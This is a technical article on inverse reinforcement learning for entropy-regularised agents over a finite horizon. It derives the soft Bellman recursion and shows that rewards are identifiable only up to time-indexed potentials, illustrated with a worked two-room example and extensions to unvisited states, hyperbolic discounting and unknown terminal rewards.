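# Recovering rewards from time-dependent soft-optimal policies over a finite horizon

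## Episodes of fixed length and soft-optimal behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers use the inverse approach for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate more easily than they can specify. Economists use much the same mathematics to estimate the preferences behind people's choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any reward that fits the observed behaviour is enough for imitation, but predicting how an agent will act in a changed environment may require the specific reward it faces.

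In one much-studied version of the problem, an agent makes a fixed number of decisions and chooses partly at random, taking better actions more often. Its behaviour changes as the end approaches, even if its reward stays the same. This change gives information about the reward, but never enough to determine it without further assumptions.

### The decision process

At each time t, the agent is in one of finitely many states s and picks an action a. The transition law P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. This probability depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones, so the process is a Markov decision process. An episode consists of T decisions, made at times t = 0 to T−1, where T is the horizon. The episode ends in a final state at time T, where the agent takes no action.

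The agent receives a running reward r_t(s, a) for each decision and a terminal reward g(s) that depends only on the final state. The running reward function may differ from one step to the next. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Processes that never end usually need γ below 1 to keep the total reward finite, but a fixed horizon also allows γ = 1.

A policy π_t(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s at time t. The subscript matters, and a policy whose probabilities depend on the time step as well as the state is a time-indexed policy. The entropy of the policy in a state,

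H(π_t(· | s)) = −Σ_a π_t(a | s) log π_t(a | s),

measures how random the choice is. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, if the agent picks uniformly. For two actions that maximum is log 2, or 0.693 (all logarithms here are natural).

The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, with a weight λ > 0, the temperature, on the entropy:

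E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t ( r_t(s_t, a_t) + λ H(π_t(· | s_t)) ) + γ^T g(s_T) ].

Raising λ makes the agent's action probabilities more uniform. As λ falls to zero, the agent comes closer to always picking the best action.

### Solving from the end backwards

The objective looks awkward, since it asks for all T sets of probabilities at once. But a decision at time t affects the future only through the next state. So if someone already knows how much each state is worth at time t+1, the decision at time t becomes a one-step problem. Let V_t(s), the soft value, be the most expected reward plus weighted entropy that the agent can obtain from state s at time t onwards. At the end there is nothing to choose, so

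V_T(s) = g(s).

Now step back one decision. The value of taking action a in state s is the reward now plus the discounted average value of whatever state comes next:

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′).

The agent then needs action probabilities m(a), summing to one, that maximise Σ_a m(a) [Q_t(s, a) − λ log m(a)]. Attach a multiplier η to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to m(a) to zero:

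Q_t(s, a) − λ log m(a) − λ − η = 0.

Only the first two terms vary with a, so m(a) must be proportional to exp(Q_t(s, a)/λ). The objective is strictly concave in m, which makes this stationary point the unique maximum. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives the value of the state,

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)/λ),

and the policy itself,

π_t(a | s) = exp((Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))/λ).

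Applying the same three steps to V_t gives V_{t−1}, and so on down to t = 0. This is the soft Bellman recursion, or soft value iteration, and Cao and colleagues state it with this terminal condition. The log-sum-exp is a softened maximum. It lies between the largest Q_t and the largest Q_t plus λ times the log of the number of actions, and replacing it with a plain maximum gives ordinary value iteration.

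Rearranging the last formula gives an identity that the inverse problem leans on heavily: for every action, including the bad ones,

λ log π_t(a | s) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s).

Notation varies. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) uses β for the discount factor, while *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses β for the temperature and numbers the decisions from 1 to T. Many treatments also fix λ = 1 and omit the terminal reward (g = 0).

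### Two rooms

A small example illustrates the recursion. There are two rooms, L and R, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. The agent makes two decisions (T = 2), with λ = γ = 1 and no terminal reward. It earns 1 for each step it begins in R and 0 for each step it begins in L, whichever action it takes.

At the last decision, t = 1, it doesn't matter where the agent ends up because g = 0. Both actions are therefore worth 0 in L and 1 in R, and the agent picks each action with probability 0.5. The soft value of L is log(1 + 1) = 0.693, which comes entirely from the entropy of the choice because the agent earns no reward there. The soft value of R is log(e + e) = 1.693.

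At t = 0, staying in L leads to a state worth 0.693 and moving leads to one worth 1.693. The difference is exactly 1, so the agent moves with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. From R, staying has the same advantage over moving, so the agent stays with probability 0.731.

| Time | Room | Q_t of stay | Q_t of move | V_t | Probability of stay | Probability of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | L | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
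| t = 1 | R | 1 | 1 | 1.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| t = 0 | L | 0.693 | 1.693 | 2.006 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| t = 0 | R | 2.693 | 1.693 | 3.006 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

We can use the identity above as a quick check. In R at t = 0, staying gives 2.693 − log 0.731 = 3.006, and moving gives 1.693 − log 0.269 = 3.006.

A second check is to sum over whole paths. Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a soft-optimal agent with λ = γ = 1 follows each possible path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Of the four paths from L, two stay in L at first and earn 0, and the other two move to R first and earn 1. The exponentials of their rewards sum to 2 + 2e = 7.437, whose logarithm is 2.006, the value of V_0 in L. The two paths that move to R first have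 a combined probability of 2e/(2 + 2e) = 0.731, as before.

The shortcut fails when outcomes are uncertain. Multiplying the path weights by the transition probabilities lets a path with a high enough reward dominate however unlikely it is, so the model describes a risk-seeking agent. The recursion avoids this because it averages over next states before taking the exponential.

### Why the policy changes with the time left

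The reward function in the two rooms is the same at both steps, but the policy changes. In L, the agent moves with probability 0.731 at t = 0 and 0.5 at t = 1. It receives the reward for being in R only if it starts a step there, and no step follows t = 1.

The policy depends on time because Q_t contains V_{t+1}, which adds up what the agent can still collect in the remaining steps. An agent three moves from a rewarding room gains nothing by walking towards it with two decisions left, but with ten left, the walk may be the best plan. An ordinary maximiser without an entropy term also changes its plans as a deadline nears. If the process never ends, the remaining horizon is the same at every step, so Gleave and Toyer assume a policy that does not depend on time.

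How much the policy changes over time depends on the environment. If the two-room agent has ten decisions instead of two, it chooses R with probability 0.731 at each of the first nine and chooses evenly at the tenth. Both rooms offer the same two destinations, so which room the agent is in makes no difference after one step, and R is worth exactly 1 more than L at every time before the end. In a long corridor of rooms, the deadline would affect earlier decisions too.

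One can also treat time as part of the state, so that "in L with two decisions left" and "in L with one left" count as different states. The policy then has no time index, but the state space is T times as large. Economists often write the model this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) uses the example of a worker who decides each year whether to retire, where the horizon is the age at death and age is one of the state variables.

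### Where the model came from

Two fields arrived at the same formulas for different reasons. In economics, the standard starting point is Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which studies how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. Using ten years of monthly data on 104 buses, Rust looked for the operating costs, including Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill lost in a breakdown, that would make the observed replacements optimal. In a footnote, he described this as solving the "inverse" problem of the literature on optimal maintenance.

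In dynamic discrete choice, the framework that grew out of Rust's work, the agent always takes the best action rather than randomising, but each action carries a random bonus or penalty that the agent sees and the researcher does not. If these shocks are independent across actions and times and follow the type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, averaging over them gives action probabilities proportional to exp(Q). Kang proves that this model, with shocks of mean zero and unit scale, has the same Q, policy and distribution of observed behaviour as the entropy model with λ = 1, so the two cannot be distinguished from records of states and actions. The proof is for infinite-horizon processes, but its main step treats a single choice with the value of the future held fixed, so the result also holds at each step of the backward recursion.

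In machine learning, the source is *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), which was aimed at prediction. Among all policies that reproduce certain averages in the demonstrations, such as the mean number of steps in each kind of state, the paper selects the one with the greatest causal entropy. Causal entropy is the sum over time of the randomness in each action, given only what the agent knows when it acts. The solution has the form of the recursion above, with the multipliers on the averages serving as reward weights. It also has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among policies that match those averages.

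One test of the approach used a simulated helicopter. Five flights of 100 time steps were produced by adding noise to a good hovering controller, and a cost function was fitted to them with both the entropy model and an earlier method that assumed optimal behaviour. The earlier method did badly because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the noisy ones. The entropy model gives every action some probability, so an imperfect demonstration is consistent with the model and still counts as evidence.

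### Working back from the policy

The forward problem is to compute the policy π_t from the rewards r_t and g. The inverse problem is to find which rewards would produce a given policy when P, γ and λ are known. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) poses the inverse problem this way for a time-varying expert policy. This formulation leaves out estimation. It assumes the action probabilities are known exactly, so more data of the same kind could not remove any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

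Very little of the reward can be recovered from the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action. Cao and colleagues give two extreme examples. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and so does a reward that is any positive amount for the observed action and zero for the others. If the two-room agent always took the best action, it would go to R at t = 0 whether a step begun there had a reward of 0.1 or 5, and an observer could learn which room it prefers but not by how much.

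The soft-optimal agent's action probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another. By the identity above, the difference between two actions' Q values equals λ times the log-ratio of their probabilities. If a step in R earned 0.1, the agent in L would move to R at t = 0 with probability 0.525. This probability would be 0.731 for a reward of 1 and 0.993 for a reward of 5. Even actions the agent rarely takes are informative, because their probabilities are never zero.

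The precision depends on the observer assuming both the temperature λ and the exponential form of the choice rule. The policy alone doesn't determine λ, because doubling λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. If the agent's choices came from normally distributed shocks with the same variance as the Gumbel ones, a probability of 0.731 would imply a gap of about 1.12 between the two actions instead of 1. The exponential rule may be a fair description of software trained with an entropy bonus, but for a person it is a modelling assumption.

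Even with both granted, the policy determines only the differences in Q between actions. The soft value V_t, which sets the overall level in each state, cancels out of these differences, and Q_t combines the current reward with the value of what follows. For example, an agent that earned 1 at t = 0 for whichever action leads to R, and nothing at t = 1, would behave exactly like the one in the table.

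Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied a related ambiguity in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to help learning agents with extra training rewards without changing which policy is optimal. They showed that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ without changing the optimal policy. Without further assumptions about the process, any addition not of this form may lead to worse policies. The only other change they allowed was multiplying all rewards by a positive factor, but this changes the policy of a soft-optimal agent with a fixed temperature. For example, doubling the reward for R raises the 0.731 to 0.881. Adding potentials still leaves such an agent's policy unchanged, and a finite horizon allows more of these additions because the potential may be a different function at every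 time step.

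## Computing every reward that a time-indexed policy allows

Turning the soft Bellman recursion round takes one line of algebra. Putting the definition of Q_t into the identity λ log π_t(a | s) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) and solving for the reward gives

r_t(s, a) = λ log π_t(a | s) + V_t(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′).

An observer who knows the policy, P, γ and λ still lacks the soft values, because these depend on the reward that the observer is looking for. Cao and colleagues show that the policy gives no help here. Pick any functions v_0, …, v_{T−1} of the state, set v_T = g, and define

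r_t(s, a) = λ log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v_{t+1}(s′).

The given policy is soft-optimal for this reward, and the chosen v_t are its soft values.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose V_{t+1} = v_{t+1}, which is true for t = T−1 because both sides equal g. Adding γ Σ P v_{t+1} to the reward above cancels its last term, so Q_t(s, a) = λ log π_t(a | s) + v_t(s). The soft value is then

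V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)/λ) = v_t(s) + λ log Σ_a π_t(a | s) = v_t(s),

since the probabilities sum to one. The soft-optimal action probabilities exp((Q_t − V_t)/λ) come out as π_t(a | s), and the argument moves on to t−1.

Cao and colleagues prove the same result for processes that never end, but they need γ < 1 and a pair of inequalities to rule out other value functions. With a finite horizon, the proof can start from the last step, so it needs neither condition and γ can equal 1. The policy only has to give every action positive probability at every state and time. If an action has probability zero at some state and time, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, and no finite reward makes the policy soft-optimal.

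We can choose one action in each state at each step and assign it any reward. Some v_t will produce these rewards, and the policy then determines the rewards of all the other actions. In the two rooms, suppose staying always earns 0. The policy in the earlier table then implies that moving earns 1 from L and −1 from R at t = 0, and 0 from either room at t = 1. We could also have set the reward for staying to 100 throughout.

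### When two rewards share a policy

The formula lists the rewards for one policy. It is often more useful to compare two rewards directly, for example a recovered reward with the one a designer intended. With g held fixed, two running rewards r and r′ have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when there are functions φ_0, …, φ_T of the state, with φ_T = 0, such that

r′_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + φ_t(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ_{t+1}(s′)

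for every t, s and a.

Suppose first that the rewards differ in this way. Then V′_t = V_t + φ_t at every step, by backward induction. This holds at T, where both values equal g. If it holds at t+1, the φ_{t+1} terms cancel and Q′_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + φ_t(s). Since φ_t(s) does not depend on the action, it shifts the log-sum-exp by the same amount, which Kang states as a shift identity. So V′_t = V_t + φ_t. It follows that Q′_t − V′_t = Q_t − V_t, so the policy stays the same.

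For the other direction, suppose both rewards have the soft-optimal policy π_t. If we write the inversion formula for each reward with its own soft values and subtract, the logarithms cancel. This leaves the required form with φ_t = V′_t − V_t and φ_T = g − g = 0. The potential must be this difference in soft values, so it is unique for a given pair of rewards.

The additions have no effect because they telescope. Over an episode, the discounted sum of φ_t(s_t) − γφ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) is φ_0(s_0) − γ^T φ_T(s_T), which equals φ_0(s_0) because φ_T = 0. When the next state is random, this holds on average. The agent's total bonus therefore depends only on its starting state, which its actions cannot change. For the undiscounted case, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that additions of this form are exactly the rewards under which all actions at a given state and time have equal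 value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

Ng and colleagues wrote their shaping term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so Φ = −φ. Potentials account for all of the ambiguity in the reward of a soft-optimal agent in a fixed environment, but only part of it when the agent always takes the best action.

Ng and colleagues also defined their terms on the transition from s to s′. With P fixed, a reward that depends on the next state affects the agent only through its average over next states, as Cao and colleagues point out. Rewards written as r_t(s, a, s′) therefore have additional freedom, since adding any term that averages to zero under P(· | s, a) leaves the policy unchanged. The rest of this section uses r_t(s, a), which is already averaged over next states. The resulting table of rewards is therefore specific to P, and two tables that agree under P may not agree under another transition law.

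### A test for a claimed reward

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether someone has recovered a reward from the right class. Let d_t = r′_t − r_t be the difference between the claimed reward and a known member. Start at the last decision. There, d_{T−1}(s, a) must be the same for every action in a state, and that common number is φ_{T−1}(s). At each earlier step, compute

d_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ_{t+1}(s′).

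Again, this quantity must not depend on the action, and its value is φ_t(s). If it differs between two actions in some state, the rewards have different soft-optimal policies.

In the two-room example, suppose someone claims that each step begun in R earns 2 instead of 1. At t = 1, the claimed reward minus the original is 0 in L and 1 in R for both actions, so φ_1(L) = 0 and φ_1(R) = 1, and the claim is consistent with the policy at this last step. At t = 0 in L, staying gives 0 + φ_1(L) = 0 and moving gives 0 + φ_1(R) = 1. These values differ, so the claim fails. The last step alone can't rule it out, because the agent picks evenly there under either reward.

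If no member of the class is at hand, λ log π_t serves as one when g = 0, as the next example shows.

### Counting what stays free

With n states, k actions and T decisions, a running reward consists of Tnk numbers. The policy has k probabilities for each state and time, but they sum to one, so it supplies Tn(k−1) independent numbers. This leaves Tn free numbers, one for each state at each decision time, which are the values of v_t (or of φ_t, when starting from a reward already known to fit the policy). Cao and colleagues count n free numbers in the same way for a reward that stays constant over time in an infinite-horizon process.

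A fraction 1/k of the reward's dimensions therefore stays free, whatever the horizon. Longer episodes provide more policy probabilities, but they add unknown rewards in the same proportion, because the reward may change at every step. Half the dimensions are free with two actions, and 2% are free with fifty. Even with fifty actions the ambiguity matters, since the free part can be arbitrarily large in every state.

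In the two-room example, n = k = T = 2, so there are 8 reward values, 4 independent policy values and 4 free parameters. The table shows the original reward and two others from its class.

| Time | Room | Action | Original reward | Reward with v_t = 0 | Reward that favours L at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | L | stay | 0 | −1.313 | −1 |
| t = 0 | L | move | 0 | −0.313 | 1 |
| t = 0 | R | stay | 1 | −0.313 | 1 |
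| t = 0 | R | move | 1 | −1.313 | −1 |
| t = 1 | L | stay | 0 | −0.693 | 1 |
| t = 1 | L | move | 0 | −0.693 | 1 |
| t = 1 | R | stay | 1 | −0.693 | 0 |
| t = 1 | R | move | 1 | −0.693 | 0 |

Setting every v_t to zero gives the fifth column, r_t(s, a) = λ log π_t(a | s), whose entries are the logarithms of 0.269, 0.731 and 0.5. The soft value of every state is then zero at every time, so an agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it the myopic reward. Its potential relative to the original is φ_t = −V_t. For example, staying in L at t = 0 has an original reward of 0, and the potentials are φ_0(L) = −2.006 and φ_1(L) = −0.693. The new reward is therefore 0 − 2.006 + 0.693 = −1.313, which matches log 0.269.

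When g = 0, the myopic reward always exists, and computing it doesn't require P. This makes it a convenient representative of the class, but it is a poor description of the agent's motives because it only restates the policy in units of reward. With a nonzero terminal reward, setting v_t = 0 for t < T adds the term −γ Σ P g to the reward at the last decision.

The reward in the last column reverses the original preference between the rooms at t = 1, when the agent earns 1 for a step begun in L and nothing for one begun in R. At t = 0 it earns 1 for an action that leads to R and loses 1 for an action that leads to L. The soft values at t = 1 are now 1.693 for L and 0.693 for R, so at t = 0 from L, staying is worth −1 + 1.693 = 0.693 and moving is worth 1 + 0.693 = 1.693. These Q values are the same as in the original problem, so the agent again moves with probability 0.731. The two rewards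 imply opposite preferences between the rooms at the final decision, but no amount of this behaviour can distinguish them.

The equations that link the reward, the v_t and the logarithms of the policy are all linear. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) uses linear algebra to study identifiability over a finite horizon, and it includes prior knowledge by writing the reward as a combination of known features. Suppose the reward is Σ_i θ_i f_i, where the features f_i are known functions of time, state and action. A change in the weights θ_i leaves the policy unchanged exactly when the resulting change in reward has the potential form. In the two-room example, suppose the only feature is 1 for a step begun in R and 0 otherwise. The test above showed that this feature doesn't have the potential form, so no nonzero multiple of it does either, and the policy determines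 the single weight. But the observer has assumed most of the answer by choosing the feature. The policy alone still allows the same class of rewards, and the feature selects one of them.

### Time as part of the state

Treating time as part of the state turns time-indexed potentials into ordinary ones. Let the joined state be x = (s, t), with every action leading from (s, t) to some (s′, t+1). A potential Φ on the joined states is equivalent to one function φ_t of s for each t, with Φ(s, t) = −φ_t(s). The agent makes a decision in Tn of the joined states, so counting one free number for each of these states gives Tn again.

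Stationary shaping, the special case in which Φ(s, t) does not depend on t, covers only a small part of the class. For instance, the potential that turns the original two-room reward into the myopic one equals −2.006 for L at t = 0 and −0.693 for L at t = 1. Someone who compares a recovered reward with the true one and allows only for a stationary potential will wrongly conclude that the recovery has failed. φ_T is zero only because the terminal reward g is known. If g were unknown, there would be another n free parameters.

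*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) observed that earlier proofs assumed that the potential of a state doesn't change, and extended shaping, a method for speeding up learning, to potentials that do. It studied agents that are still learning, alone or alongside others, whose designer may want to revise the shaping reward during training. That purpose requires only that changing potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged. The inverse problem also needs the converse, that no other change to the reward preserves the policy. For soft-optimal agents, this follows from subtracting the two inversion formulas. A potential that changes over training may also differ at the same step of two episodes, whereas φ_t is the same function at step t of every episode.

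### States that the agent never visits

So far, the observer has known π_t(a | s) for every state and time. An observer who sees only episodes learns the policy just at the states and times the agent reaches. If the two-room agent always starts in L, it is never in R at t = 0, so the observer can't learn what it would do there. The rewards for staying and for moving in R at t = 0 are then both free, whereas only one number was free when the policy was known.

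These rewards do not affect what the agent does. From a reachable state, the agent can only move to reachable states, so the soft values along all possible episodes depend only on rewards in situations that can occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, proves that adding h_t(s, a) to the reward leaves the probabilities of all episodes unchanged exactly when h is the sum of a potential term and a term that is zero at every combination of time, state and action that can occur. The theorem assumes no discounting and no terminal reward.

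Half of the proof takes two steps. First, the old and new rewards have the same optimal policies, because under any policy the potential term adds the average of φ at the starting state, which the policy can't influence, and the second term adds nothing. Second, all optimal policies produce the same distribution of episodes, because a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution of episodes and the optimal one. This divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same.

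A soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so which combinations of state and time can occur depends only on P and the starting state. An observer can therefore work out in advance, without knowing the reward, which combinations will never appear. If N of the Tn combinations can occur, the episodes supply N(k−1) policy numbers and leave Tnk − N(k−1) reward numbers free. For the two-room agent starting in L, N = 3 and 5 of the 8 reward numbers are free. A larger share is free in a corridor of ten rooms where the agent starts at one end, has ten decisions, and can either stay or step forward. At time t it can have reached only the first t+1 rooms, so N = 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 out of 100. Of the 200 reward numbers, 145 are free, compared with 100 if the observer knew the policy everywhere.

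When the agent is a piece of software, we can read its action probabilities for any state and time, but they may not be soft-optimal everywhere. If training only rewarded the agent for episodes from a fixed start, its probabilities in situations that never arose did not affect the optimum, so nothing pushed them towards soft-optimal values. Putting them into the inversion formula would produce precise-looking rewards that the training does not support.

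The theorem also covers continuous states and actions, such as the position of a robot arm and the force on it. In this setting, "never occurs" becomes "occurs with probability zero". If the arm's position has a continuous distribution, each exact position has probability zero, so the reward there can take any value, even if the arm passes arbitrarily close. The observer can therefore infer the reward at a particular point only by assuming that the reward varies smoothly. The theorem treats rare but possible situations as visited, and how accurately a limited number of episodes determines the rewards in them is a question of error rates.

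### Discounting that is not exponential

The cancellation in the proof relies on each step of delay multiplying a reward by the same γ. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) for some k > 0. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the ratio of each weight to the previous one rises towards 1.

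Skalse and Abate (2025) use the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results a step later gives 30. Going home ends the episode and gives 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent now prefers to go home. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees it and goes home at once. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises.

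They then make each agent choose actions at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the value of each action. For the naive and the sophisticated agent, they prove that two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when the action values differ by a function of the state alone. This is the same condition as before, but with values computed in each agent's own way. Both agents restart their discounting at every step, so their policies have no time index and one potential per state is enough. The proofs assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and leave out the entropy bonus. The values therefore ignore the agent's own later randomness, and the theorems don't apply as stated to soft-optimal agents.

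The new reward no longer has a simple closed form. Suppose k = 1, and we raise the reward at some step by 12 and lower the reward one step earlier by 6. An agent at the earlier step weights the 12 by 1/2, so the changes cancel. But an agent one step before that weights the −6 by 1/2 and the 12 by 1/3, for a net gain of 1. Exponential discounting with a factor of 1/2 would give zero at both steps. Each change therefore requires further corrections at all earlier states. Skalse and Abate show that working backwards always yields a suitable reward for any chosen potential.

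This ambiguity is a more serious problem than the ordinary kind if the observer wants to correct for the agent's impatience. The observer might record a hyperbolic agent, recover its reward, and compute what the agent would do if it discounted exponentially with some γ. In nearly every environment of this type, unless γ equals d(1), any true reward has an alternative that fits the recorded behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data, but has a different best policy under γ.

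Skalse and Abate do not characterise the resolute agent, mainly because its policy may depend on time. The case is easy if the reward may also change from step to step and the agent weights its entropy bonus in the same way as its rewards. The agent's fixed plan then maximises a sum with weights d(t), and the backward recursion applies with γ replaced at step t by d(t+1)/d(t). With that replacement, all the results above, including the inversion formula and the count of Tn free numbers, hold as long as the weights are positive.

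### Penalties other than entropy

The entropy bonus can be seen as a penalty, −λH, on concentrating the probabilities. Other penalties give other kinds of random behaviour. Let Ω(m) be any smooth, strictly convex penalty on the action probabilities m in a state, so that the agent maximises Σ_a m(a) Q_t(s, a) − Ω(m) at each decision. Adding the same constant to Q_t(s, a) for every action a still raises the maximum by that constant and does not change the maximising m. Potentials therefore do not change the policy under any such penalty.

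Whether other changes can go unnoticed depends on the policy. If every action has positive probability, the maximum occurs where Q_t(s, a) minus the derivative of Ω with respect to m(a) is the same for every action. Working through the algebra gives Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) = b_t(s, a), where

b_t(s, a) = ∂_aΩ(π_t) − Σ_{a′} π_t(a′ | s) ∂_{a′}Ω(π_t) + Ω(π_t),

with ∂_a standing for the derivative with respect to the probability of action a. The observer can compute b_t from the policy. For the entropy penalty, it reduces to λ log π_t(a | s). Putting b_t in place of the logarithm in the inversion formula gives all the rewards for the policy, and the equivalence theorem goes through as before.

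Some penalties let the agent drop an action, and then less of the reward can be recovered from the policy. Take Ω(m) = ½ Σ_a m(a)². With two actions, the agent takes the better one with probability (1 + gap)/2, where the gap is the difference between their Q values, and with probability 1 once the gap reaches 1. In the two rooms, a reward of 0.5 for each step begun in R makes the agent move from L at t = 0 with probability 0.75, from which the observer can recover the gap. With a reward of 1 or 5, the agent always moves, so the policy gives only a lower bound on the gap, as it would for an agent that always takes the best action. Under the entropy penalty, the agent never drops an action, because the logarithm makes the penalty infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero.

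## Deciding what is known about the end of the episode

The count of Tn free numbers assumes that the observer knows the terminal reward g. In a ten-move game scored on the final position, the rules give g. With recorded behaviour, though, an analyst often sets V_T = 0 only because the backward recursion needs a starting value, without asking whether the agent cared where it ended up. That choice can determine which reward the analyst recovers, and a good fit to the behaviour doesn't show that the choice was right.

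### When the observer knows the terminal reward

Knowing g forces φ_T = 0 and leaves the potentials at all T decision times free. To see why it helps so little, write the inversion formula for the last decision:

r_{T−1}(s, a) = λ log π_{T−1}(a | s) + v_{T−1}(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) g(s′).

The observer knows every term on the right except v_{T−1}(s), which is the same for every action, and so learns the difference in reward between any two actions in the same state at the last decision. In the two rooms, where g = 0 and the agent chooses evenly at t = 1, staying and moving must have the same reward at that step, as they do in all three of the rewards tabulated earlier. The same calculation one step earlier needs V_{T−1}, whose level in each state is still unknown, so it cannot be carried back any further.

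If the running reward is the same at every step, the differences learned at the last decision also apply at all the earlier ones. How much of the reward this determines depends on the transition law, and can be checked for a particular environment with a rank test. In episodes of fixed length, the reward can be identified at best up to a constant, because adding c to the reward at every step raises the total of every episode by c(1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1}), whatever the agent does.

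### When the terminal reward is unknown

An observer who doesn't know g has to recover the pair (r, g). Two pairs (r, g) and (r′, g′) have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when

r′_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + φ_t(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ_{t+1}(s′) and g′(s) = g(s) + φ_T(s).

The proof for known g also works here, except that the induction starts from V′_T = V_T + φ_T. The final potential φ_T is now free in every state, so the class has (T+1)n dimensions. In the two-room example, 6 numbers are free instead of 4.

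If the running reward may vary over time, the extra n dimensions matter little. Choosing φ_T = −g and setting every earlier potential to zero makes the terminal reward zero and changes only the last running reward, which becomes r_{T−1}(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′). Setting g = 0 in this case is therefore a convention that rules out no behaviour.

A time-constant running reward can't absorb g in this way, because changing its last step means changing all of them. But it has another way to compensate. Take any function φ of the state and use it as the potential at every time from 0 to T:

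r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) and g′(s) = g(s) + φ(s).

Neither φ nor P depends on time, so r′ is also constant in time. The new pair (r′, g′) has the required form, so it has the same soft-optimal policy. Assuming that the reward is constant in time therefore does not rule out any stationary shaping. This shaping gives n dimensions of equivalent pairs, because g′ − g = φ, so different choices of φ give different pairs. Adding a constant to every running reward while leaving g unchanged gives one more dimension, so there are at least n + 1.

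In the two-room example with γ = 1, let φ be −1 in R and 0 in L. The original reward of 1 for each step begun in R then becomes 1 for each arrival in R, including by staying there, minus 1 if the episode ends in R. The two rewards have the same total along each of the four possible paths from L.

| Rooms at times 0, 1 and 2 | Steps begun in R | Arrivals in R | Ends in R | Arrivals less ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
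| L, L, L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, L, R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L, R, L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L, R, R | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For paths that start in R, the schemes differ by 1 for the first step, which the agent can't influence. The same counting works for any number of decisions, and also if the door between the rooms sometimes sticks. So we couldn't tell the two schemes apart by watching longer episodes, as long as the scheme that rewards arrivals also keeps the penalty for ending in R.

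The same algebra shows why a good fit is no evidence about g. Choosing φ = −g turns any time-constant reward with any terminal reward into

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) g(s′), with g′ = 0.

An analyst who wrongly assumes g = 0 will always find a time-constant reward that reproduces the policy exactly, but it will be the true reward distorted by the missing g.

### Recordings that stop before the agent does

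Wrong assumptions of this kind are easy to make when the agent continues after the recording ends. The agent then acts as if its terminal reward were V_T, the soft value of everything it can still do after that point. Suppose again that the two-room agent makes ten decisions, but the analyst has only the first nine. In each of these, the agent goes to R with probability 0.731. When the recording ends, R is still worth exactly 1 more than L.

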